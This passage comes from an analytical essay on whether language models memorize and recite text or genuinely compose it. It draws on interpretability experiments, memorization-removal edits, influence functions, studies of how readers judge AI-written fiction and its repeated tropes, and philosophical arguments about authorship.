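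Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence of planning in couplets. When they altered the rhyming features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but with the alteration still in place, the models reached the new rhyme just as often from the old words as from the new ones. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning and return to the sound of the first line near the end.

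Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so their methods probably explain much of the difference in their results. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word. That push may have been enough to produce the rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a modest contribution from the words that came before it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easily researchers can mistake information about a coming rhyme for a plan. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a simple statistical method could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads accounted for most of the effect, but it did almost nothing in every other model,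 including Llama 3.1 70B. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but relied on the last word of the first line instead. The 63 per cent figure is rough because the study used only five pairs of prompts.

When given the carrot line, the smaller Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found no sign that it had planned this. Features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, when cues from the first line's sound and its idea of compulsion combined. The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to write code that sorted a list by the second item in each entry, which required a comma and, several tokens later, the number 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma,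 and the program failed its test.

A good rhyme therefore doesn't prove that a model planned it, since a model can improvise a decent ending such as "a crunchy habit." Planning seems to become more common as models get larger, and all of these models are weaker than the best ones now in use. But the plans researchers have found cover only a line of verse or a few tokens of code. None of these experiments followed a plan through an essay or a story, where Flower and Hayes's writers did most of their planning.

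### Removing recitation

If reciting and composing depend on different parts of a model, it should be possible to damage one ability without the other, just as a brain injury sometimes impairs one ability and spares another. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

The method depends on how sharply a model's penalty rises when someone shifts its parameters in a particular direction, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. Suppose we test two shifts on 1,000 passages. The first ruins the model's memory of a single passage, which adds 10 to the penalty there and nothing elsewhere, so the average rises by 0.01. The second disturbs something every passage needs, such as subject-verb agreement. If it adds only 1 to the penalty on each passage, the average rises by 1. The average penalty over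 many texts therefore barely rises in a direction that matters to one passage, but rises steeply in a direction that matters to many.

Merullo and colleagues estimated this steepness, or curvature, from about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the flattest directions from parts of three later layers in OLMo 2 7B, keeping those that made up 60 per cent of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could reproduce 48 tokens exactly from a 64-token prompt for 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized passages. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. After an earlier method, which uses examples of memorized text to find what to remove, the model could still complete 60 per cent of the quotations.

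| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the score before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

One of the reasoning tasks used an invented language, similar to pig Latin, whose rules were in the prompt. The model's recall of rare facts fell more than its recall of common ones. It could still name the largest city in most countries, but its score for naming the heads of companies fell by 78 per cent.

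In one arithmetic problem, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. The edited model set out the same steps as before and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues looked at 20 samples of the edited model's writing and describe them as still very diverse. That is weak evidence that the model could write as well as before, because diverse text can be bad and they didn't have readers compare its prose from before and after the edit.

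### Is recall tangled up with everything else?

A year earlier, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) had concluded in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that recitation would be very difficult to suppress without harming the model. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training them in two versions. Both versions were trained on the same text, but one was also trained on passages from web pages published after the original corpus. Any difference in recall between them must therefore come from those passages.

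After a single exposure to a new passage, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, or only about five if the researchers had shuffled the passage's tokens. With repeated exposure, models that were better at predicting language generally memorized longer stretches, and they usually memorized ordinary prose more easily than shuffled text. It seems that the better a model already predicts English, the less it has to learn to recite a particular page.

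The researchers also gave a model the opening of a memorized passage and replaced the activations for part of that opening with ones from random text. Some of the later words changed, which shows that they depended on the opening. Others stayed correct, apparently because the model could predict them from the words just before. The model thus recites partly by using the same mechanisms it uses to write new sentences. Huang and colleagues also found that existing methods for removing memorized passages often left the text recoverable with a slightly different prompt, while making the model worse.

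What Huang and colleagues measured is mostly compatible with what Merullo and colleagues measured. Huang and colleagues predicted damage, and the later edit by Merullo and colleagues did some damage to facts, arithmetic and prediction. Huang and colleagues also argued that memorized text is not held in a few dedicated components. Merullo and colleagues did not find such components either, since the directions they removed were spread across large parts of three layers.

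Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. A model that got each token right 93 per cent of the time would complete only about 3 per cent of 48-token passages without a mistake, and after one mistake it would be continuing from the wrong words. The collapse in recitation therefore doesn't show that the edit erased the passages. In a test based on Huang's, Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompt, and the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Some of the text was evidently still in the model, and they warn that more could resurface with further training.

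The two studies are consistent if recitation needs both general knowledge of the language and something specific to each passage. Removing the specific part stops the recitation but leaves most other abilities working, while removing the general knowledge would stop both recitation and composition. On this reading, models resemble the patient who lost his familiar verses but still made his own sentences. Neither study produced a model that could recite but not compose. It is still disputed whether anyone can remove the specific part completely without unacceptable damage to the model, and so far nobody has.

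### Which documents does an answer depend on?

Another way to tell recitation from composition is to find out which training documents an output depends on. Retraining without each document in turn, as Tiwari and colleagues did with a small model, costs too much for large ones, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

1. Work out which small changes to the parameters would make the answer more probable. Call this list of numbers g.
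2. Work out which way the document pushes the parameters during training. Call this d.
3. Correct d for curvature, because parameters move further in flat directions than in steep ones. This means multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of a table of curvatures.
4. Multiply the corrected numbers by those in g and add up the results: influence = g · H⁻¹d.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and a document would move them by 0.3 and 0.4 after the correction. If the answer's log probability rises by 2 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the influence is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the document would make the answer about 22 per cent more likely. A real document has a tiny effect. Because a real model has billions of parameters, researchers have to approximate H. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature with a closely related approximation.

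In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was usually spread over many documents, so typical outputs did not seem to come from a handful of memorized passages. The documents that most influenced a small model's output often just shared words with it, while those that most influenced the largest model's output were more likely to share its theme. Word order still mattered a great deal. A document that mentioned two linked phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and answer had almost no influence.

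In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues ranked five million documents by their influence on how models with 7 and 35 billion parameters answered factual questions and simple mathematics problems. Each factual question depended on its own set of documents. The most influential ones contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. Many of them showed how to solve that kind of problem, in words, formulas or code, and the same documents tended to help when the numbers changed.

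This supports the defenders, since a model that learns a method from many examples and applies it to new numbers is not looking up the result. But the sample was a small part of the corpus, and influential documents could lie outside it. For facts, Tyler Chang and colleagues found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) that keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding documents that state a fact. The documents that most affected the model's answer often did not state the fact, although the two sets overlapped more as models grew.

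The edited model's mistake about the sheep need not conflict with Ruis's result, even though arithmetic suffered along with facts. The model still followed the procedure of working out each city's flock and then adding them up, but it could no longer do one of the sums correctly. A model may well learn a method from the many documents that share it and still rely on narrow, specialised machinery for the calculation.

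Prose might divide in a similar way, with a letter's quotations depending on particular documents and its structure on thousands of other letters. This is a guess, though, because Ruis and colleagues tested only facts and mathematics.

### One common cause or many entries?

Evans and Davies's test is whether a single mechanism produces all the performances that share a pattern. Davies argued in 1990 that neural networks with distributed activations could not pass it. He required inputs with something in common to share an identical internal property that sends them all to the same mechanism. In a network, the word "coffee" gets slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no such property.

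Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. Language models represent similar words and sentences with similar lists of numbers, and in her view these lists don't have to be identical if they are close enough for the same mechanism to handle them. With this change, she argues, models can meet Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, which is knowledge of a rule that guides behaviour without being written out anywhere in the system.

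The weaker requirement alone would not rule out a store of text, because kNN-LM also places similar passages close together and then looks up what followed them. Budding's case therefore depends on evidence of a common cause. For this she cites Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 altered one layer of an early model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new location in response to differently worded prompts too, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. If it had memorized each sentence about the tower separately, the edit should have changed only one of them.

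Lindsey and colleagues found an even clearer example in Claude's arithmetic. One feature responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It helps with 36 + 59 and is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared, which it could work out from the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude has memorized this entry in the addition table but uses it in many different tasks, just as Evans's speaker uses the word "Harry" in ten sentences.

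Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained tiny models on an artificial language that resembles Evans's. Any of 50 words in group M could come before any of 50 words in group N, and groups P and Q worked the same way. The models soon learned to predict an N word after an M word, even in pairs left out of training. The researchers then invented words by choosing lists of numbers between the average M word and the average P word. After an invented word near the M average, the models predicted an N word, so they had learned something about the group as a whole.

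The largest of these models lost that knowledge after far more training on the same sentences. Even a word exactly at the M average no longer led it to expect an N word, although it still did fairly well with the real words. It began much like Evans's speaker with twenty words and became more like the speaker with a list. Large language models rarely see most of their training text often enough for this to happen.

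Merullo's edit is weaker evidence about Davies's condition. Many passages vanished together, but separate entries in Davies's imaginary grid would also vanish together if a nutrient they all needed were missing. Influence functions don't settle the question either, because one document can help a model learn many separate entries.

Budding cautions that a successful edit may show only that changing a layer can control the answers, and not that the layer normally produces them. This is the best objection to her argument. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing a fact worked about as well in layers other than the one where it seemed to be stored. Similarly, if someone hangs a notice with a new address in an office, all ten receptionists may start giving that address, even though each had learned the old one separately. Ma and Rui have a related worry about rhymes, that the activations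 researchers insert might have effects the model's own activations don't.

Edits also spread less than they would if related facts had a common cause in the model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that models often failed to update other facts that followed from the edited one. Grosse's finding about word order suggests the same. A person who learns that George Washington was the first president can usually answer both "Who was the first president?" and "Which president was Washington?", but a model may need to learn each direction separately.

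An experimenter can avoid the problem with the notice by removing something without replacing it. Hanna and Ameisen did this when they set the features for planned words such as "accountant" to zero, and the models became less likely to write "an" where it was needed. The same features respond to those words in other contexts, so they are plausible common causes, and the models evidently use them without researchers intervening. So far, this evidence covers little more than the choice between "a" and "an".

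## How well do language models write?

A clerk who writes dull but clear letters knows how to write, and so does a teenager who writes dreadful love poems. Poor prose alone is therefore not evidence that a language model doesn't know how to write, but the kind of fault can help distinguish a weak writer from a store of text. When a store holds nothing suitable, it returns somebody's good prose on the wrong subject. A weak writer responds to the actual request, but with clichés, muddled comparisons and an ending that explains the moral.

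### Writing like Atwood or Murakami

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. Both received the same instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and an account of what should happen in the new passage. The researchers took this account from a real passage by the author.

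At first the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had only these instructions to go on. The researchers then gave GPT-4o further training, making a separate version for each of 30 living authors:

1. They cut the author's complete works into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage.
3. They trained the new version to write each passage from its description.
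4. They kept the test passage out of the training, then gave the new version a description of it and asked for 450 words or fewer.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They read a human passage and a machine's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The table gives the odds ratios, with the share of choices that went to the machine in brackets.

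| Judges and question | Instructions only | After training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, on style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Writers, on quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, on style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, on quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio of 8.16 is the odds of choosing the machine's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means an even split. If judges choose the machine's passage in 74 of every 100 comparisons, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.85, and the human passage's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8.1, even though the judges choose the machine's passage only about 2.85 times as often as the human one.

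When the machine had only instructions, the writers strongly preferred the human passages. After the training, they preferred the machine's passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrow one for quality. The general readers already liked the machine's prose before the training and liked it more afterward.

One comparison used passages imitating Tony Tulathimutte, whose character Kant comes out by email and is almost disappointed when nobody minds. GPT-4o, working from instructions, wrote that the next few weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". Two of the three writers who judged the passage objected to that simile, and the passage lost to one written by a human. The version of GPT-4o trained on Tulathimutte's books described the replies to Kant's email as "a turbocharged Like button". All three judges preferred its passage to the same human one.

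The researchers helped the trained versions by regenerating passages that left out some required content and having GPT-4o correct grammar and logical slips. The instructions also specified what would happen in each passage, which is much of what Flower and Hayes call planning. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a model can put given ideas into good words, which it can, at least for a page or so.

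### Was the improvement copied?

If a language model only stored text, training it on Atwood's books would improve its passages by putting more of her sentences in them. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore checked for copying. In the rare cases where a model repeated wording from the original passage, they discarded the output and generated another. They also searched each author's complete works for phrases that appeared in the final passage. For five of the 30 authors they found none. The highest overlap was 10.2 per cent, for Kazuo Ishiguro, and consisted of 20 words in four phrases. The passage in the style of Colson Whitehead shared 30 words with his books in only two phrases, which looks more like copying. Some of the shared words had also appeared in the instructions.

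The check was necessary because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that similar training can also make models recite long passages from copyrighted books. The check would miss a borrowed image that the model had reworded, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that the judges were admiring the author's own sentences.

Further training on an author's books thus made the model better at writing passages that the author had never written. The amount of training text varied widely, since Tulathimutte had published two books and Murakami's model learned from 22, but it had almost no correlation with the improvement across the 30 authors. The size of a store of text ought to matter, because a larger one is more likely to contain something close to what is wanted, whereas a skilled writer can pick up a style from two books.

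However, GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included work by many of these authors, so the extra training may have taught it little about them. It may mainly have removed habits the model acquired when its developers trained it to be a polite assistant. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions alone and only 3 per cent of those written after the extra training. Clichés explained part of the writers' dislike of the earlier passages, but almost none of their judgments of the later ones. If so, the training mostly uncovered an existing ability, but it was still an ability to write new passages.

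### Readers, writers and critics

The general readers and the writers seem to have wanted different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons judges gave in the same experiment. General readers mostly praised prose for being clear and easy to follow. Writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division and argues that it explains why studies of machine writing contradict each other. Readers who focus on the surface, mostly non-experts, look for readability and rich language, while a second group, mostly experts, cares more about how a theme develops.

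General readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08 before the extra training and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the writers. General readers did have a preference on average, but their individual tastes varied widely.

Larger comparisons also find that the public likes machine prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in 2026, and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* describes an experiment by Deena Skolnick Weisberg's team at Villanova University, in which each participant read one short story. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also gave higher ratings to stories labelled with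 a human author's name, whether or not the label was true.

According to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek report on the same research, 1,682 people rated only six stories, three of them by humans. Three stories are too few to represent human fiction, so the result may depend heavily on which three the team chose. Another 905 people read a human story and a machine's on the same theme and guessed which was which. In one experiment 52 per cent were right, and in the other only about 40 per cent. Random guessing would rarely give a result as low as 40 per cent, so many of those readers had apparently noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

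Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, told reporters that coherent, pleasant prose is almost to be expected from a system trained on so much human writing. He is probably right, but people who write well have usually read a lot too, and his remark leaves open whether the system stored the text or learned how to write from it.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred machine-written passages, then interviewed them. Many said they were no longer sure they could tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Opinion among other professional writers ranges from dread to enthusiasm. The Telegraph India's *To be, or not to be* cites a survey of 258 published novelists in which 51 per cent expected AI to replace their work entirely. Defector's *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* reports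 that the Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk has boasted of using AI in her creative process. Neither is strong evidence that AI writes well, since it can replace novelists because it is cheaper, even if its prose is worse, and a novelist can get ideas from a tool that writes badly.

Critics have been more specific about the faults. Like GPT-5's whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", they are the faults of a bad writer. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) complains that a model asked for "literary" prose fills it with hushes, hums and held breath, as if a subtle style meant writing about quiet things. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) objects to comparisons that stop making sense when the reader thinks about them. It also quotes a model's story, which OpenAI's chief executive published in 2025 to show off the model, where constraints are "humming like a server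 farm at midnight".

Such faults don't prove that a machine wrote a text, though. Both articles treated them as signs that AI had written a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* reports that the foundation that runs the prize investigated, was satisfied that the author had not used AI, and made him the overall winner. A columnist in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren't inevitably 'not art'* disliked the same story, but it reminded him of his own teenage attempts to write like Raymond Chandler. He finds that AI prose often resembles the work of a teenager with too high an opinion of his talent, a harsh judgment that still assumes models are writing.

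### Elias and the lighthouse

A reader may enjoy one machine-written story, but after several the resemblance is hard to miss. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving short requests such as "Write a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Of these stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of the same 11 words. Three of the words were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

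Hamilton and Mimno tested whether this shows that models repeat what they have stored. They counted how often the words appear in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in the pretraining data | Stories in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
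| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

If a model drew on stored fiction in proportion to what it held, the name Elias would appear about four times per million words, but it appears about 600 times as often as that. Models use the name 46 times as often as even the post-training stories, where it is most common. The story that models write most often is therefore not the typical story in their corpus. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) makes a related point by comparing stories that people and models wrote for the same Reddit prompts. If the models had memorized the human stories, their own should have resembled them closely.

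The pattern probably comes from post-training. Only 3.8 per cent of the stories in the post-training data contain any of the 11 words, but the share rises with each stage. It is 3.0 per cent where the model learns from example answers, 8.0 per cent where it learns which of two answers people or programs prefer, and 10.9 per cent in the final stage of trial and reward. A slight preference can grow quickly in this kind of training. In an invented example, a model sets 1 per cent of its stories in a lighthouse, and each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.5. After 12 rounds, 57 per cent of its stories would have one.

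Nobody has yet shown that this is what happened. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, and they could examine only OLMo's data. They suspect that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content, both common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves the stories about lonely lighthouse keepers. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also points to post-training. It compares how people, base models and post-trained models continue the same openings, and reports that post-training narrows the range of themes, feelings and styles.

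The lighthouse that recurs in the models' stories looks like what Ryle called a habit. But the experiment also encouraged habit, because "Write a story" sets no particular requirements and the model starts each time with no memory of its last attempt. A novelist who forgot each story once she finished it might return to the same village quite often. There must also be a common cause, since forgetting doesn't explain why different models make the same choice, and similar post-training is a plausible one. Hamilton and Mimno say they also saw similar behaviour with more complex requests.

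### Tidy plots

Models also resemble each other in how they build a story. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model work out a writing prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five other models write stories from the prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time. People checked a sample of the answers and mostly agreed with them.

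| Feature | Human stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The main character is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

A program could tell human stories from machine-written ones with a score of 93.2 out of 100, using only questions about narrative, not style. Claude's plots escalated the least, and GPT often used gossip to move a story along, but the five models were still closer to one another than any of them was to the human authors.

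The human stories came from Books3, which several developers have used for training. A model that only stored such stories would reproduce their flashbacks, loose ends and doubtful heroes. The models have evidently learned to tell stories differently from the fiction they were trained on. Removing famous stories that the models might have memorized did not change the result.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models on variety. It compares thousands of human stories, written by many authors and chosen for publication by editors, with thousands by each model. Any person who wrote that many stories would repeat himself. A tidy plot isn't necessarily bad either, and many good detective novels have one. Explaining the moral is harder to excuse, because it suggests that the writer doesn't trust the story or the reader.

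Tests of creativity show a similar combination of competence and repetition. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), compared models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro with 100,000 people. The main task was to name ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. A program scored each list by the average distance in meaning between its words. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the participants did better on average than any model. GPT-4 also put "microscope" in more than half of its lists. The test doesn't penalize repetition across lists, so the same list scores well each time. Naming unrelated nouns is also very different from writing. On short pieces such as haiku and plot summaries, human writers kept an advantage over the models.

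### Mending a draft

Writers can fix many of these faults by revising, if they notice them. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022) reports that professional writers who tried an AI writing assistant said it lacked taste and intentionality. The paper's explanation is that a model learns from good and bad text alike and gets the same reward for predicting either. Post-training has since given models strong preferences, but the many lighthouses in their writing suggest that a preference can fall short of taste.

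Models can improve their own sentences when someone tells them what to look for. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu, in *Can AI Writing be Salvaged?* (2025), hired professional writers to edit more than a thousand machine-written paragraphs and sorted the faults the writers corrected into seven kinds, such as cliché and needless explanation. They then had models find and rewrite passages with the same kinds of fault. Expert judges mostly preferred the paragraphs edited by people, but the models' edits also showed promise.

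Russell and colleagues applied this method to 278 of Gemini's stories, with Gemini as the editor. Their program still recognised the stories as machine-written almost as easily as before, with a score of 93.9 instead of 95.5, because the plots had not changed. This shows that a model can clean up a story sentence by sentence and leave its larger weaknesses alone, though Gemini might have been able to rebuild a plot on request, since the instructions had asked only for better phrasing. An experienced writer might discover while replacing a cliché that the whole scene was false, and cut it.

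Plot faults are harder to find than clichés because two contradictory sentences may be pages apart. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov planted contradictions in human stories to test whether models could find them. The best models of the time struggled, even with more time to reason, and did worse as the stories got longer. A model that can't detect a contradiction won't repair it. Stories that models generated contained plot holes at more than twice the rate of the human originals, though newer models may well do better.

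### Learning from finished books

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman has argued that such weaknesses follow from how models learn. In *Process vs. Product*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, he reasons as follows:

1. A model learns by predicting finished texts.
2. A finished text doesn't show how its author produced it. The Sherlock Holmes stories contain nothing about how Conan Doyle devised the plots.
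3. Hard writing tasks depend on that process. The author of a textbook may stop in the middle of a chapter because an idea needs to come earlier, and go back to change the outline.
4. So models will be poor at such tasks until someone trains them on the steps.

The essay compares this with arithmetic. Schools teach long multiplication as a procedure and don't expect children to guess it from a list of answers. GPT-4 failed all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. Newman also described how training on the steps might work. Google had trained a model on the sequence of programmers' edits, and from a blank file it built a program much as a person would, writing a working skeleton first and adding the details later. Alternatively, a model could learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. He doubted that this would extend easily to novels, because somebody would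 have to judge a million of them.

This is Aristotle's complaint about the teachers of debate, and it no longer applies to tasks with checkable answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics and coding problems by rewarding it for correct answers and for setting them out in the required format, without showing it how to reason. As training went on, the model wrote longer workings and began to stop, reconsider a step and try another approach. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Training of this kind is now standard, and OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof is strong evidence that models can carry out a long task whose steps nobody has shown them.

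Newman's doubt about novels has lasted better, because no program can check a novel the way it checks a sum. Programs that score fiction still disagree with human readers fairly often. Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata partly got around this problem in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025). They gave a model a summary of a novel so far and had it write a plan for the next chapter. They rewarded it according to how much the plan raised the probability that a second model assigned to the real next chapter. A plan that sends the heroine to her brother's house earns a reward if she also goes there in the real chapter. Human judges generally preferred chapters written from these plans to chapters written without the training.

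The method shows that finished books contain more information about planning than Newman allowed, since a good plan makes the finished chapter easier to predict. But it rewards a model for guessing what a particular author did next, so a better idea that the author never had would get no reward. It also works one chapter at a time, and the model can't go back to change earlier chapters.

How well models can sustain a long work by themselves remains uncertain. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that no model could yet balance plot, theme and quality over many thousands of words, though they expected this to change. The models in Russell and colleagues' study wrote 5,000-word pieces with tighter chains of cause and effect than the human authors did, so incoherence is no longer the typical fault at that length. Pangram flagged nearly a fifth of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels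 on Amazon as largely AI-generated, but a detector can't show whether those novels are coherent from start to finish, or how often a person had to step in to keep them so.

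## Must a writer mean something, and does the skill show a mind?

Someone could accept that a language model had produced a new and competent novel and still deny that it had written one. John Warner, an American writing teacher, takes this view in his book *More Than Words*. Hillman (2025), in *How can I know what I think till I see what I say?*, says that the sentence "ChatGPT cannot write", near the start of the book, explains the rest of it. In a passage that Hirsh (2025) quotes, Warner describes writing as an act of thinking and feeling, and as "communicating with intention", whereas he holds that models only generate syntax.

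Warner illustrates his view with examples. The Bulwark's *Against the Bullshit Machines* retells his story of writing a scene for a novel five years after his father died, and crying harder than he had at the time. Publishers Weekly's *More Than Words* describes a case he finds shameful. In 2023, staff at Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write a condolence statement after a mass shooting at another university. Warner thinks this let them address the tragedy without having to grapple with it.

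The complaint about Vanderbilt seems fair, but it would be just as fair if the staff had copied the statement from a book of model letters or paid a stranger to write it, because it concerns what the senders failed to do. Warner has another argument, about how writing happens. In a talk covered by The Student Life's *John Warner on defending writing from AI*, he said that writers keep returning to earlier parts of the work, and that text produced in seconds can't be writing. But speed is a poor test, since Avdo Međedović composed thousands of lines as fast as he could sing them. Models trained like R1-Zero also go back over earlier steps. Warner's claim that a writer must mean to tell somebody something is harder to dismiss.

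### Authors, ghostwriters and exercises

Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, give this view its most careful form. They list six features of normal writing:

1. The author intends to write and knows that they are writing.
2. They know what they are writing about.
3. They address a reader.
4. The text is about something.
5. They want it to have some effect on the reader.
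6. The words are their own, which rules out copyists and compilers.

Writers usually address a reader and want an effect, but neither is essential, because people also practise typing, make notes for themselves and write for fun. An author is someone who has engaged in normal writing. ChatGPT's texts can be about something, but van Woudenberg and colleagues think they lack the other five features.

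An author must also answer for the text. Readers can ask her to explain or justify it, praise or blame her for it, and demand an apology or damages if it harms someone. Van Woudenberg and colleagues adopt the view that asserting even a single sentence means putting it forward explicitly and taking responsibility for its truth. ChatGPT has more than once produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam." If a guidebook author wrote that, we could hold it against her. ChatGPT can't take responsibility for anything, so they conclude that it asserted nothing. Likewise, it can produce the words "I promise to help you paint your house" without making a promise.

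This account of authorship is persuasive. Van Woudenberg and colleagues deny that what ChatGPT produces has an author unless a person adopts it. For example, a snail's trail on the beach that looks like "I love you" is not a declaration until your partner adds "Really!" and signs it. But they say in a footnote that they do not deny that ChatGPT produces writings.

A person can be the author of a text without having the skill to write it, because authorship depends on taking responsibility for the text. When a ghostwriter writes a footballer's memoir, the footballer signs it, collects the praise and has to defend the opinions in it, but may be unable to write a decent paragraph. Van Woudenberg and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a secretary knows an executive's mind so well that she writes his letters without being told what to put in them. They count the executive as the author,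 although the writing skill is the secretary's.

The ghostwriter still communicates on someone else's behalf, but a student doing a writing exercise may not be communicating for anyone. Suppose she has to write to an imaginary landlord about a broken boiler she doesn't have. She isn't complaining to anyone or asserting anything, and even if the letter includes a threat of legal action, she hasn't threatened anyone. Yet if the letter is good, she knows how to write a letter of complaint. Teachers set such exercises so that pupils can practise the skill before anything depends on it.

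So the skill doesn't require a reader or any responsibility for what the text says. But the student did intend to write a letter of complaint, and neither case shows that someone could write without intending to produce a particular kind of text.

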